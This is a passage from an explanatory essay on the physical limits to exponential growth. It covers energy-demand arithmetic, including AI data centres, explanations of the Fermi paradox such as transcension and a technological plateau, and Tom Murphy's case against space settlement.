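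Economic value might not be subject to these limits on computing and energy, since a better song doesn't need more atoms than a worse one. But if the economy grew 2 per cent a year, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years, and the Galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. This makes growth at the modern rate look like a temporary phase, though it isn't a proof, because nobody knows how much value an arrangement of atoms can have.

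### How soon would Earth run out of room?

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of Blue Origin apply the same kind of arithmetic to energy. Blue Origin, the rocket company Bezos founded, would benefit if industry moved into space.

They start from world energy demand of 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts, and suppose that it grows exponentially at a constant rate r. The time to reach any limit is then

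t = k/r,

where k depends mainly on the natural logarithm of how far away the limit is. Because of the logarithm, a limit a thousand times higher adds only 6.9 to k. Doubling the growth rate roughly halves the time to every limit.

| Limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to 100 °C | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
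| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion would have to outrun light | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

The oceans hold enough deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to last about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, the supply would last only 147 years.

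The last row follows from the cube rule. For energy to grow at rate r, the civilization's radius has to grow at r/3, so its edge would have to move faster than light once the radius exceeds 3/r light years. At 15 per cent growth, that happens only 20 light years from home, when the civilization has taken in stars with a combined output of about 130 Suns.

The figure of 15 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation. Nachtrieb and Smith take it from the growth of AI's electricity use over the past five years, but the graph behind it shows the capacity of data centres in general, which also handle services such as email and video. In their table, they apply this rate to all the energy people use. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of its energy. If only data centres' energy use grew at 15 per cent, the early limits would arrive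 about forty years later.

Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation has AI's energy demand growing at 15 per cent a year and all other demand at 2 per cent. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium is gone by 2200. The simulation keeps both rates constant, although the paper lists several things that could slow AI's growth, such as higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data.

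Boiling is far too high a limit for a planet where people live. Using 600 times as much energy as today would warm the planet by 6 degrees. At 15 per cent growth, that would happen in 43 years, and much sooner if robot factories doubled every year.

Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's demand keeps growing. Their table also suggests that slower growth would give a civilization more time than expanding into space. At 15 per cent growth, a civilization would have 204 years even if it captured the Sun's entire output, while one that stayed on Earth and grew at 3 per cent would have 330 years before the planet boiled.

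Companies have begun to plan for the first of these choices anyway. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres, in an application that mentions progress towards using all of a star's energy. Supporters of such projects point to nearly constant sunlight and free cooling in the vacuum of space. The cooling uses no water, but it requires large radiators. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of them.

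### What can a silent sky show?

If expansion is easy for a determined minority, some civilization should have done it already. Even at a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilization could cross Corbet's model Galaxy in about 114 million years, including stops to build more probes. That is around 1 per cent of the Galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no confirmed sign of another civilization, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

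According to the transcension hypothesis, we see no sign of other civilizations because they have all gone inward. We would also see none if civilizations were extremely rare or usually destroyed themselves, so the lack of evidence doesn't help us much in deciding which explanation is right.

Suppose the Galaxy has produced N civilizations, and each has an independent chance p of expanding visibly. The chance that none has done so is (1 − p)^N. For that chance to be at least 50 per cent, p can be no higher than about 1 in 144,000 if N is 100,000, or about 1 in 15 if N is 10. A silent sky is evidence that N × p is small, but it doesn't show whether civilizations are scarce or whether they rarely expand.

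If civilizations are common, Smart's argument therefore requires them to develop with extraordinary consistency. Biological development isn't nearly reliable enough to support a failure rate as low as 1 in 144,000, and Smart notes that an embryo's survival is very uncertain early on. He would reply that failures become rare in later stages, but a civilization could launch self-copying probes during its early ones.

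His hypothesis makes predictions that astronomers could test. Each civilization's stray radio and television signals should stop, without exception, when it enters its own singularity. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in an inner ring of the Galaxy, where the oldest civilizations would already have left. Astronomers can't begin the first test until someone detects several civilizations. They might be able to do the second sooner, but a shortage of planets with life in the crowded inner Galaxy could have other causes, such as more frequent stellar explosions.

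The astrophysicist Robin Corbet considers transcension an extreme explanation and prefers a more ordinary one, which he calls "radical mundanity". He supposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, and that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above our own. In his account, no civilization builds shells of solar collectors around stars, because none can or none needs that much power. He chose 100,000 because it is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between one civilization and ten billion, and he admits that this is somewhat arbitrary.

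Corbet's argument requires every civilization to choose not to let self-copying probes spread everywhere, though even modest technology might be enough to build them. He identifies this as possibly the argument's weakest point. He suggests two reasons for stopping the probes: they might turn on their makers, and an explorer would be bored after meeting perhaps 100 civilizations no more advanced than itself. In his example, probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light would reach that many civilizations after 1.85 million years and about 1,800 light years, having explored roughly 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

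If 100,000 civilizations each got bored after exploring 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy, together they would still cover it 100 times over. Even if they skipped regions that others had already explored, some probes should have passed near the Sun. Corbet's explanation allows for this, because people have hardly searched the Moon or Mars for old machines, and he thinks visitors would find Earth uninteresting. But it implies only that probes are few and unobtrusive, not that none have come here.

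His evidence for a technological plateau is also thin. He cites research that found scientific papers and patents becoming less disruptive, and signs that Moore's law and improvement in the fastest supercomputers have slowed. These observations fit the economists' finding that ideas are getting harder to find, but they don't show that progress will stop just above our present level. The price-performance of AI chips has continued to improve exponentially.

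Corbet acknowledges that the silence would have a natural explanation if there were very few civilizations and their technology was modest. He rejects that possibility mainly because it would make humanity special, which conflicts with his starting principle that we are probably average. That principle has been useful in astronomy, but we can't use it to work out how many civilizations exist.

Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, argues that minds with boundless memory and perfect communication would have no use for a technological civilization, so the universe might contain very advanced intellects that build nothing. This is also consistent with the lack of detected alien signals, but only because it predicts almost nothing that a telescope could see.

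Astronomers have searched for the most ambitious kind of expansion, a star wrapped in solar collectors, which would give off waste heat as infrared light. Corbet reports that one recent search found 54 candidates and another found seven, though a critic has questioned both sets and none has been confirmed. One confirmed example would refute Corbet's theory and seriously damage Smart's, which allows for only brief or subtle engineering by young civilizations. Another failed search would show much less, since it would rule out only large, nearby and wasteful structures.

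### Murphy's case against living in space

The physicist Tom Murphy thinks space settlement is a fantasy, which would be a simple explanation for why we have detected no alien civilizations. In Do the Math's *2025* (2025), he examines the closest thing we have to a settlement, the International Space Station. Rockets resupply it about every 45 days. It recycles less than half of its oxygen, and its crew would run out of water within a year without deliveries. It burns about 7 tonnes of fuel a year just to stay in orbit. Running it costs more than a million dollars per person per day.

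The problems get worse farther from Earth. A person on the surface of the Moon or Mars would receive more than 100 times the usual dose of radiation on Earth. Murphy calculates that about 25 years of this exposure would double the lifetime risk of cancer, unless people lived underground. No sealed habitat has kept people alive without outside air, water and food for more than 16 months, and the one that lasted that long was steadily using up its initial supplies.

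Murphy expects enthusiasts to answer that these are early steps. He replies that many impressive feats lead to nothing further. In 1958 two men took off from Las Vegas in a small aeroplane and stayed up for about 65 days, refuelling 128 times from a truck driving beneath them, but nobody went on to live in the air. His list of failed fads also includes supersonic airliners, jetpacks and self-driving cars. Self-driving cars were a poor choice for 2025, when Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars, and including them shows how easily someone can mistake a slow start for a failure.

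Most of his evidence concerns human bodies, so, like Becker's objections to living on Mars, it matters less to writers who expect machines to do the travelling. Engineers can shield a robot's electronics or build in spares. Corbet, who is unenthusiastic about galactic empires, thinks robotic exploration would be far cheaper than sending people, especially if the probes could copy themselves. He also cites a proposal to send very small probes to the nearest star at up to a fifth of the speed of light, a trip that would take a few decades.

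Murphy also doubts that anyone will keep paying for space once fossil fuels run down and populations shrink. Robots that could do human work would make falling birth rates matter less. Orbiting data centres might provide a commercial motive, but only if they were cheaper than data centres on the ground, and nobody has yet operated one large enough to show whether they would be.

His point about supply lines is harder to answer because it also applies to machines. Suppose a robot colony on the Moon makes 90 per cent of its mass from local rock and imports the rest. Every time the colony doubles, its imports must double too, so in the long run it can grow no faster than launches from Earth. At 99 per cent, each tonne from Earth supports 100 tonnes of colony instead of 10, but growth still depends on launches. The last 1 per cent would probably include the computer chips, which need some of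 the most complicated factories ever built. No machine in space has yet made even a tenth of its own parts from local material.
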